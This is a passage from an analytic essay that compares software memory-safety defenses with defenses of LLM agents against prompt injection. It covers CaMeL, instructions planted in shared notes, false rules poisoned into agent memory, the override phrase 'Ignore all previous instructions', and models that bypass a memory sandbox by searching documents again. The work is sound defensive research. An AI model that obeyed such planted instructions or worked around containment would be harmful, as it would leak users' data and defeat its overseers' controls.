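The density of flaws is stronger evidence. Vander Stoep reports about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Android's C and C++, and 0.2 per million lines of its Rust. The Rust figure rests on a single flaw, an overflow in an image decoder called CrabbyAVIF, which Google fixed before release. That is a small sample, but even the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million. Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to search it. But at the density of C and C++, 5 million lines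 would contain about 5,000 flaws, and it is hard to believe that researchers have missed nearly all of them.

The overflow also shows why Google kept its mitigations. Android's memory allocator surrounds large pieces of memory with guard pages that a program can't access, so the overflow would have crashed the program rather than produced a usable exploit.

Using Rust didn't slow Android's developers down, either. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. The developers weren't randomly assigned to a language, though many worked in both.

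### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification can rule out flaws in existing C code without a rewrite. It uses a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every allowed input, and a proof checker confirms each step. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

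The proofs start from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition that a programmer has written into the code as a check). The work took a few weeks.

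The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where these tests call the libraries. A program that calls a library in some other way may still hit a flaw. The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed amount of memory and a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most phones have Arm processors and run different compiled code. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing can also pass, unless an assertion catches the mistake.

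*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) gives an idea of how much work verification takes. AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million, or 240 for each line of code. Software checks the proof, so nobody has to read it, but people still have to read the theorem to make sure it states what they care about, and they have to trust the hardware model. The project found 11 bugs in xv6 and also one in the published hardware model it relied on.

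Nobody has specified which internal states of a language model are valid, so there is no comparable theorem to prove about them. A defender can still limit what the model is able to do.

### An email assistant with two models

CaMeL, a 2025 design, divides an agent's work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Simon Willison's dual LLM pattern, in which the model that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. Suppose a user writes, "Summarize Monday's meeting notes and email the summary to Julie." The notes are in a shared folder, so a stranger may have edited them.

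A planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
notes = find_file("Monday meeting notes")
summary = ask_reader("Summarize these notes", notes)
send_email(to="Julie", body=summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them in a variable that the planning model never sees. The second line passes the notes to a separate, quarantined model, which can read untrusted text but has no tools. This model returns a summary, and the interpreter records that the summary came from the notes. Before sending the email, the interpreter can check a security policy, such as a rule that text from a private file may go only to people allowed to read that file.

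Suppose the notes contain an instruction to email them to a stranger. The quarantined model may be completely fooled, but it can only return text. The program contains one email, addressed to Julie, and nothing in the notes can add a second. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity for agents, because the agent can use its tools only in ways the plan allows.

The record of sources matters when the plan takes a value from untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to email a summary to everyone who attended the meeting, the addresses have to come from the notes, and an attacker can add their own address there. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the attacker the summary. To stop this, the interpreter needs a policy that restricts who may receive private text, whatever addresses the notes supply.

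A plan can also contain a choice. For example, a user might ask an agent to order laptops if the notes show that the budget passed. Anyone who can edit the notes can then decide whether the agent places the order. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation of control-flow integrity, since the user's request allowed both outcomes. The attack on the passwordOK variable works the same way.

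### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to several others. They compared agents without CaMeL, agents that each used it separately, and agents using an extended version called multi-CaMeL. Their security test adapts AgentDojo and has 949 attack cases for each of five models. They also used a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, to measure how many of 112 professional tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

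| Defense | Attack success | Change in tasks completed, five models | Change in tasks completed, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9 percent | Baseline | Baseline |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2 percent | 21.6 points lower | 13.4 points lower |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0 percent | 24.8 points lower | About 14 points lower |

The average attack rate hides large differences between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1 percent of the time on GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 percent on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had no successful attacks to block on GPT-5.5, though an adaptive attacker might do better against that model without CaMeL. Using a fixed set of attacks matters less when testing CaMeL, because its protection doesn't depend on how an injection is worded.

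CaMeL completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, partly because its planning model has to write code for tool output it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent can look at the output and then decide how to use it. The researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well. The drop was smaller with better models, probably because they write better programs. But a planner can't follow installation steps in a document it isn't allowed to read, however well it programs.

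The tests of CaMeL used no security policies, so they show only how well it protects the choice of actions. They don't show how well it prevents a permitted email from carrying private data to the wrong person, or how many more tasks would fail if it blocked such leaks.

### Where the tracking stops

The 0.2 percent of attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents all had the same cause. In a demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a system to summarize job applicants' data and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, a coordinator had the data summarized, and a third agent sent messages. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

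The first two agents correctly handled the text as data. But the coordinator then put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to its plan. The applicants' data leaked even though every agent had followed CaMeL's rules. The third agent's model didn't have to mistake data for instructions, because the software had changed the text's status from untrusted to trusted when passing it on.

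Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts. One holds instructions, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other holds data, which the receiving agent's planning model can use by name but can't read. Telephone companies did essentially the same thing when they moved commands to a separate channel. No attack in the benchmark succeeded. The task completion rate averaged only 3.2 points lower than CaMeL's, and the confidence intervals for the two versions overlapped on every model.

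Tracking can also fail inside a single agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) studies information-flow control, the general method of labeling data by source and blocking it from sensitive uses. Both CaMeL and a similar system, FIDES, combine this method with separate planning and reading models. The difficulty is that a value can depend on untrusted text without being copied from it. Consider this program:

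```
rejected = False
if "no" in reply:
    rejected = True
```

If the reply contains "no", the second assignment runs, and the interpreter can label its result as dependent on the reply. Otherwise the assignment never runs, and "rejected" keeps its original value and trusted label, even though the reply determined that outcome too. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL doesn't label an assignment it never runs. Stricter tracking would label the variable in both cases, but it would also label many harmless values and block more legitimate work. Designers often relax the tracking to keep a system usable, and reviewers can't easily tell which attacks each exception allows.

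### A false rule in an agent's memory

Many agents save notes in a database for later conversations. These notes are ordinary text stored outside the model's internal state, and they affect the model only when a tool reads them back. Because the notes outlast the conversation, an attacker who gets a false rule into them can cause harm long after the model has discarded that conversation's internal state.

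In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested defenses against malicious instructions saved in an agent's memory, using nine open-weight models. In the first of four sessions, the agent looked up company rules and saved what it found, including an attacker's rule to forward outgoing email to an outside address. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack counted as successful if the agent emailed the attacker or sent the confidential document to anyone else without authorization.

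Two of the models behaved differently when Leong repeated parts of the experiment, so the clearest results come from the other seven, with 40 runs per model for each defense:

| Defense | What it acts on | Attack success, seven models |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 99.6 percent |
| Two filters | The user's request | 100 percent |
| A classifier and a small judge model | Retrieved documents | 100 percent |
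| Four written safety rules | The system prompt | 100 percent |
| Memory sandbox | The tool that reads stored notes | 0 percent |

The two filters checked the user's request, but the false rule arrived in a document. The classifier and the judge checked that document and never flagged it. Both were weak, though, and three leading models recognized the same document as malicious, so checking documents may still be useful.

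One of the written safety rules prohibited emailing any address that the user hadn't provided in the current session. All seven models broke it. Leong then tried software that removed such addresses, along with forwarding instructions, from stored notes before the model saw them. On three of the seven models, this cut attack success from 100 percent to zero. Much the same restriction thus worked when software applied it, at least against this fixed attack. An attacker could try disguising the address so the software wouldn't recognize it.

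The memory sandbox is cruder because it lets the agent list the names of its stored notes but not read them, which defeats much of the purpose of having a memory. In every run without an attack, sandboxed agents still attempted the ordinary email task, but that task didn't require a stored note, and Leong didn't test tasks that did.

Some models also got around the sandbox by searching the company documents again and finding the original rule when they couldn't read the stored one. In tests on a cloud service, attacks succeeded despite the sandbox in 39 of 40 runs on Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 on gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 on GLM-5. In a separate experiment on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1, none of 905 attacks succeeded after Leong removed both the memory tool and the document search. A containment measure has to cover every route to the harmful text, and here the second route was document search,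 which the agent needed for its normal work.

The sandbox also left the false rule in the database. A test of GPT-5.4 without a sandbox shows how dangerous such a leftover rule can be. The model stored the attacker's rule in all 40 runs but never emailed the attacker when the user asked only for a draft. When Leong supplied the text of the update and asked GPT-5.4 to send it, the model sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs. The tools were simulated and the search nearly always returned the malicious document, so these rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

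### What removal would mean for a model

Containment limits the agent's actions but doesn't correct the state that produced them. Suppose the planted text in Monday's notes says to report that the budget passed, when it actually failed. CaMeL's quarantined model may put this in its summary, which the interpreter then sends to Julie, as the user asked. Every check passes because the recipient, the tool and the recorded source are all correct, but Julie gets a false report and may spend the money. The checks would also pass if a phrase in the notes made a recurrent model forget the vote and leave it out of the summary.

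To remove the flaw, designers would need a model in which no untrusted text could cause this kind of error. The nearest example is a model that uses attention instead of pure recurrence. Its design, rather than its training, prevents overwriting, much as a bounds check does. But its attention can still be diverted, and it can still confuse roles.

In a sense, CaMeL removes the risk of state corruption for its planning model, because an attacker can't corrupt the state of a model that never reads the attacker's text. But this protection can't extend to the model that has to read the notes.

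Android's developers face a similar limit with unsafe Rust, but only about 4 percent of their code can contain the unchecked operations, so reviewers can concentrate there. In the email task, however, the exposed model writes everything that Julie reads. Protecting it would require a design that lets the notes determine what the summary reports but not how the model carries out the task. ASIDE's rotation signals this distinction but doesn't enforce it.

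## Why the contest over memory corruption lasted, and how the cases compare

By 2013, researchers could make an existing C program memory-safe without rewriting it. Two tools, SoftBound and CETS, add code that tracks which memory each pointer may use and checks every access. Formal proofs show that the two together catch every out-of-bounds or stale access. But the checks more than doubled average running time, and the tools never came into general use.

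### Defenses too slow or awkward to use

The obvious alternative was to rewrite old programs in a safer language. Szekeres and colleagues called this unrealistic because billions of lines of C and C++ already existed, and because operating systems and similar programs need the low-level control these languages give. Most defenses therefore had to work on old code without slowing it down much. The developers of each defense reported these slowdowns, on test programs that weren't always the same, so the figures are only roughly comparable:

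| Defense | Average slowdown | Largest slowdown | In general use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBound with CETS | 116 percent | 300 percent | No |
| Data-flow integrity | 104 percent | 155 percent | No |
| Control-flow integrity with a shadow stack | 21 percent | 56 percent | No |
| Write integrity testing | 10 percent | 25 percent | No |
| Address randomization of whole programs, 32-bit | 10 percent | 26 percent | No |
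| Canaries | About 0 | 5 percent | Yes |
| Non-executable memory | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Before a program reads a value, data-flow integrity checks that the last instruction to write that value was one the source code allows. Write integrity testing limits each write to the objects it may reach according to an analysis of the source code. Either defense would have stopped the attack on the login program's name field in many memory layouts. None of the defenses in general use stopped it.

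Szekeres and colleagues concluded that defenses rarely spread if they slow programs by more than about 10 percent. The rules of a Microsoft security contest suggested a limit of 5 percent. Most versions of Linux randomized only the addresses of libraries, because randomizing the main program's address as well would have slowed programs by about 10 percent. The main program therefore stayed at a fixed address, where attackers could find code to reuse.

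Write integrity testing is fairly fast, but software makers still didn't adopt it, which Szekeres and colleagues attribute to compatibility problems. Programs load libraries that other companies wrote, and the programs' developers often don't have the source code. Under write integrity testing, every object in memory has a number that determines which instructions may write to it. An unprotected library creates objects without these numbers, so a legitimate write to one of them can raise a false alarm and stop the program.

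### Six exploits that beat two mitigations

Each mitigation in general use guards only one stage of an attack, and attackers learned to combine techniques. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012 that got past both non-executable memory and address randomization. The targets included Firefox, Internet Explorer, Adobe Flash and a file server. Each exploit made the program reveal an address, which defeated the randomization, and then reused code already in memory, which non-executable memory allows. Canaries, which protect return addresses, didn't help because every exploit diverted a function call instead.

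In five of the six cases, the target program also ran scripts supplied by the attacker, such as the JavaScript on a web page. A script could read the leaked address and build the rest of the attack on the victim's computer. The designers of address randomization had mainly worried about attackers who had to guess addresses remotely.

The list shows that each mitigation could work as designed while the attack as a whole succeeded. It contains only successful exploits, so it doesn't show how many attempts the mitigations stopped.

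### Mapping an attack as a graph

Defenses also failed because people used them in conditions their designers hadn't assumed. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, call this problem fragility and offer a way to test for it before an attacker does.

They draw memory corruption as a graph. Each point is something an attacker can do or know, and each arrow is a step that leads from one point to another. Some steps have several requirements. To make a function pointer lead to useful code, for example, an attacker needs both a stray write and the address of that code. A very small part of the graph looks like this:

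stray read → leaked code address → knowledge of where the code is

stray write + knowledge of where the code is → changed function pointer → choice of the next function

The full graph has more than 50 steps that a defense can block and four kinds of knowledge that it can withhold: the location and content of code, and the location and content of data. For each of 40 defenses, the researchers recorded which steps it blocks and which knowledge it withholds. A program then starts with what every attacker has, an input and some allocated memory, and keeps adding capabilities whose requirements the attacker now meets until there are no more to add. If the attacker's final capabilities include a goal such as running arbitrary code, the defense is fragile by design.

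In the small example, address randomization hides where the code is. But the top line lets an attacker with a stray read find it and still choose the next function. Researchers took more than a decade to show that randomizing code could not stop code reuse by itself, though the problem is easy to see on the graph.

SoftBound has a faster mode that checks only writes, on the assumption that an attacker has to write to memory to corrupt it. But a stray read can also load the wrong value into a variable, and if the program uses that value as a pointer, the effect is much the same as an overwrite. The graph analysis automatically found all four known attacks on this mode.

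Combining two good defenses can also open a gap. Suppose a program has an old part in C, protected by control-flow integrity, and a new part in Rust. A stray write in the C part changes a function pointer, and the Rust part then calls the function. Control-flow integrity doesn't check the call because it covers only the C part, and Rust doesn't check it because it treats every pointer it receives as valid. The researchers found 55 minimal sets of memory-safety defenses for C that block every attack goal when used alone. Only four of them remain secure when combined with Rust. All four keep pointers from becoming invalid, whereas most of the others act only when the program uses a bad pointer.

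CaMeL had a similar gap when one protected agent passed untrusted text to another as a request.

Some defenses also depend on the hardware. Control-flow integrity assumes that attackers can't change the program's code or run new code from data pages, but current graphics processors, which run most machine learning, prevent neither. On these processors, every defense in the study that guards only against diverted jumps becomes fragile, while memory-safety defenses are unaffected.

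The graph contains only attack steps that researchers already know, and it treats a step as fully blocked even if a real defense blocks it imperfectly, as coarse control-flow integrity does. Finding no attack path in the graph is therefore much weaker than a proof that none exists. Most of the failures in the study were already public, so the study mainly shows that designers could have found them earlier.

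### Common flaws, harder exploits

This history can be read as a defeat for the defenders. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman et al., 2025) attributes about 70 percent of all vulnerabilities reported each year to memory-safety errors, citing Microsoft, MITRE and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. "All vulnerabilities" is probably too broad, since Microsoft's figure covers its own products, but the number fits large C and C++ code bases. Android's share was 76 percent in 2019, before Google wrote much of its new code in Rust.

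That share can't show whether mitigations worked, because a perfect mitigation would stop attackers from exploiting flaws without lowering the number that people report.

The other reading is that mitigations made working exploits expensive. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, makers of internet-facing software had quietly accepted that they couldn't eliminate exploits. They tried instead to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them, and even those attackers would be reluctant to use one up on an ordinary target. The Morris worm's overflow worked without a second flaw, but an attack on Firefox usually needs two. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, so an attacker has to exploit one flaw in the code that displays the page and another to escape the sandbox.

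Tests of an AI model give a rough idea of how much harder it is to exploit a flaw than to find one. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's model on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds but took full control of only ten programs. Some of those crashes would have been useless to an attacker even without mitigations, so mitigations don't account for the whole difference.

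HEAL Security's *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos* reports that Mozilla's AI-assisted search for flaws also confirmed the value of protections it had already shipped. The report is secondhand, and Mozilla was judging its own work.

The two readings are compatible. Memory flaws remained common in C and C++ for decades, but they became harder to exploit over the same period. Mozilla describes the result as a draw.

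### Whether attackers win until defenses are principled

Williams-King and colleagues expect the same contest over language models. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers create "more principled" defenses, meaning systems designed for security from the beginning, ideally with mathematical guarantees. Their main argument is that attacking takes less effort than defending. Bloggers can maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while defenses take substantial work and often fail against a new kind of attack. They also point to image classifiers, which attackers can fool by changing a few pixels. After some 9,000 papers on that problem, researchers still had no satisfactory long-term defense.

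The software record partly supports them. The clearest fall in memory-safety flaws came on Android after Google adopted Rust, which is a principled defense in this sense. Szekeres and colleagues found a way around every policy they compared except complete memory safety. CaMeL also fits the pattern, because its protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

But the prediction doesn't define winning. If it means that someone with enough money can get through, attackers were winning in software throughout and would still be winning against most careful designs. Unprincipled defenses have already made a difference if winning requires attacks to be cheap and reliable. The adaptive attack on Gemini 3.6 Flash described earlier failed in more than nine out of ten scenarios. That resistance, which developers achieved with training and filters, isn't good enough for an agent that handles bank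 transfers, but it's far better than when a single stock phrase worked on almost anything.

Williams-King and colleagues also write that no effective defense against memory corruption has ever withstood further scrutiny from attackers. Taken literally, this is wrong. In the graph study, Safe Rust, data-flow integrity and an older system called CCured each blocked every attack goal on its own. SoftBound with CETS has proofs of memory safety, and it failed to spread because of its runtime overhead.

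A milder version of the statement is easier to defend. Few people used CCured or SoftBound, so attackers had little reason to look for ways around them, and their survival is weak evidence that they are secure. Rust has had much more attention and has done well, but its programs can contain unsafe code. Carlini and colleagues report a memory-corruption flaw in the unsafe code of a program that runs virtual machines and is written in a memory-safe language, though their model could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. Williams-King and colleagues recommend Rust and formal verification, so they were probably thinking of defenses added to C and C++.

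### What it costs to attack and repair a model

A programmer can repair a buffer overflow by adding one length check. They can then rerun the attack, and can also verify by reasoning that no oversized input will get through. A developer who trains a model to resist an attack can only rerun the attack, and even if it fails, a different wording might still work.

Retraining can also change behavior unrelated to the attack, as SecAlign did with school mathematics problems. A patch can break a program too, but programmers can usually tell which parts it affects.

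Repairs can be slow. Williams-King and colleagues report, for example, that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override system prompts on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. OpenAI then introduced training in the instruction hierarchy, but they note that later jailbreaks still exploited the confusion between system and user text.

Attempts are also cheap. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then over n attempts

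chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. An attack with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average to succeed. If each attempt costs one cent, a defense that cuts the success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the average cost of a successful attack from ten cents to a dollar. That would hardly deter anyone, though it looks like a large improvement on a benchmark. By comparison, guessing a random 32-bit canary takes billions of attempts.

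Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that resists one version of an attack may resist similar ones. An attacker who has to reach a particular person's agent may also get only a few tries before someone notices. The formula fits best when the attacker can practice on the same model in private.

Attackers can reuse a successful attack against everyone who uses the same model, as they can with a flaw in a popular browser, so each target takes less effort. But a shared model can also help the defender, because a company that runs it on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. It can't do this with a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

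The contest in software lasted so long mainly because old code stays in use, and that cause is weaker for models. C programs from the 1990s are still running, while companies replace their leading models every few months. A safer design could therefore spread within a few years if its drawbacks were small. So far, the strongest designs have had large drawbacks. In one test, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by more than 20 percentage points. A company considering CaMeL has to weigh security against completed tasks, much as a company considering SoftBound in 2013 had to weigh security against speed.

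Developers also struggle to measure how well a defense works, because they often test it only against attacks that predate it. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defenses and got past most of them, although attack success rates had been very low in most of the original evaluations.

Memory-safety researchers made a related mistake with SoftBound's faster mode, testing the code more carefully than the assumption that only writes matter. But they now have a fairly complete list of what a memory flaw lets an attacker do, and can check a new defense against all of it. Nobody has a comparable list of what an attacker can do to a language model with text. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on the skill and persistence of the people or programs attacking the model, and a good result may only mean that they stopped too soon.

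### Apple's 273 fixes and faster patching

AI is now changing the costs on the software side. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total, the model found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. In another case, the model wrote an exploit that gave an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, in less than a day and for less than $2,000. The exploit bypassed address randomization and another kernel protection.

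The change was sudden. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These exploits attacked only the engine, and an attacker would also have to escape Firefox's sandbox to take over the computer. But for an unnamed browser, Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Mitigations that work mainly by making exploits laborious to write lose much of their value when a model can do that work for a few thousand dollars.

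Defenders can use the same tools. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

The number of fixes Apple releases has risen as well. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything* counted 84 fixes in the May 2026 updates and called this about average. Zero Day Initiative's *The July 2026 Apple Security Update Review* (2026) counted 37 in June and 210 in July, though SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026) gives 187 for July. On September 14, Apple released 273 fixes, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The Apple Security Update Review for September 2026* (2026). Attackers were already using one of the flaws it fixed,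 which let them log in to a Mac's screen-sharing service without valid credentials.

Zero Day Initiative attributes the September total to AI-assisted discovery. That explanation is plausible, but the release also included Apple's new operating systems for the year and covered ten products and versions. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026) gives more direct evidence from an earlier update. Five of its 37 entries credit AI tools from Anthropic, OpenAI or Z.AI, and other researchers may have used such tools without mentioning them.

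That update, released on June 29, contained fixes that Apple would normally have held for iOS 26.6. ITPro's *Apple is speeding up software patching due to AI security concerns* reports that Apple told Reuters it was concerned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. SC Media's *Apple releases early security updates, citing AI-driven exploit acceleration* (2026) adds that Apple had seen no sign of attacks on any of the flaws. According to AppleInsider's *Apple is delivering security updates faster to beat AI hackers*, Apple now intends to release even minor security fixes as soon as possible.

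A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, but a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn it into an exploit. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview does this much faster and without help, so everyone who hasn't installed the update is at risk sooner. Finding flaws has also become faster than fixing them. As of April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the possible vulnerabilities the team had found.

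Carlini and colleagues expect a difficult transition, after which defenders will benefit more than attackers. Mozilla is more confident and argues that the number of flaws is finite and that defenders can now find them all. The simple model used earlier for Android suggests some caution. If programmers fix a share r of all flaws each year and new code adds n, the total settles at

number of flaws = n / r

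In the earlier example, new code added 200 flaws a year and the total held steady at 1,000. Fixing 80 percent of all flaws each year instead of 20 percent would lower that total to 250. Better searching greatly reduces the total, but the total reaches zero only if new code stops adding flaws. AI can also help reduce the number of new flaws by checking code before release. However, Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, which might make its bugs harder to find.

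Making flaws easier to find has a less certain benefit for language models. Mozilla removed the 271 flaws from Firefox by fixing them one by one. A developer who finds 271 successful prompts can train the model on them, but has no way to know how many other prompts would still work.

### The five families side by side

The last column of this table rates the evidence that the counterpart protects language models. It doesn't rate the original software defense.

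| Software defense | What counts as a violation | Who enforces it | How attackers responded | Counterpart for models | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | A change to a secret value beside the return address | Checks that the compiler adds to the program | Wrote past the canary without touching it, or read its value first | Detectors that read the internal state, and secret-key tests | Good on known attacks, weaker on new ones, and little testing against adaptive attackers |
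| Non-executable memory | Running an instruction from a page marked as data | The processor | Reused code already in memory | Training and design changes that separate instructions from data | Good on fixed attacks, mixed on adaptive ones, and poor when the attacker supplies false data |
| Address randomization | None, but a wrong address usually crashes the program | The operating system | Guessed the address or made the program leak it | Random markers and votes among altered prompts | Weak, because many attacks don't depend on the secret |
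| Control-flow integrity | A jump to a destination that the design doesn't allow | Checks in the program, with help from newer processors | Used only allowed jumps, or changed only data | Checksums on weights and cached keys | Strong in principle for altered bytes, but no protection against text |
| Memory-safe languages | Access outside an object or after its deletion | The compiler and checks in the running program | Looked for flaws in unsafe code and in older C and C++ | No full counterpart, but CaMeL limits which actions untrusted text can cause | Strong in benchmarks for the choice of actions, but none for preventing false or missing information |
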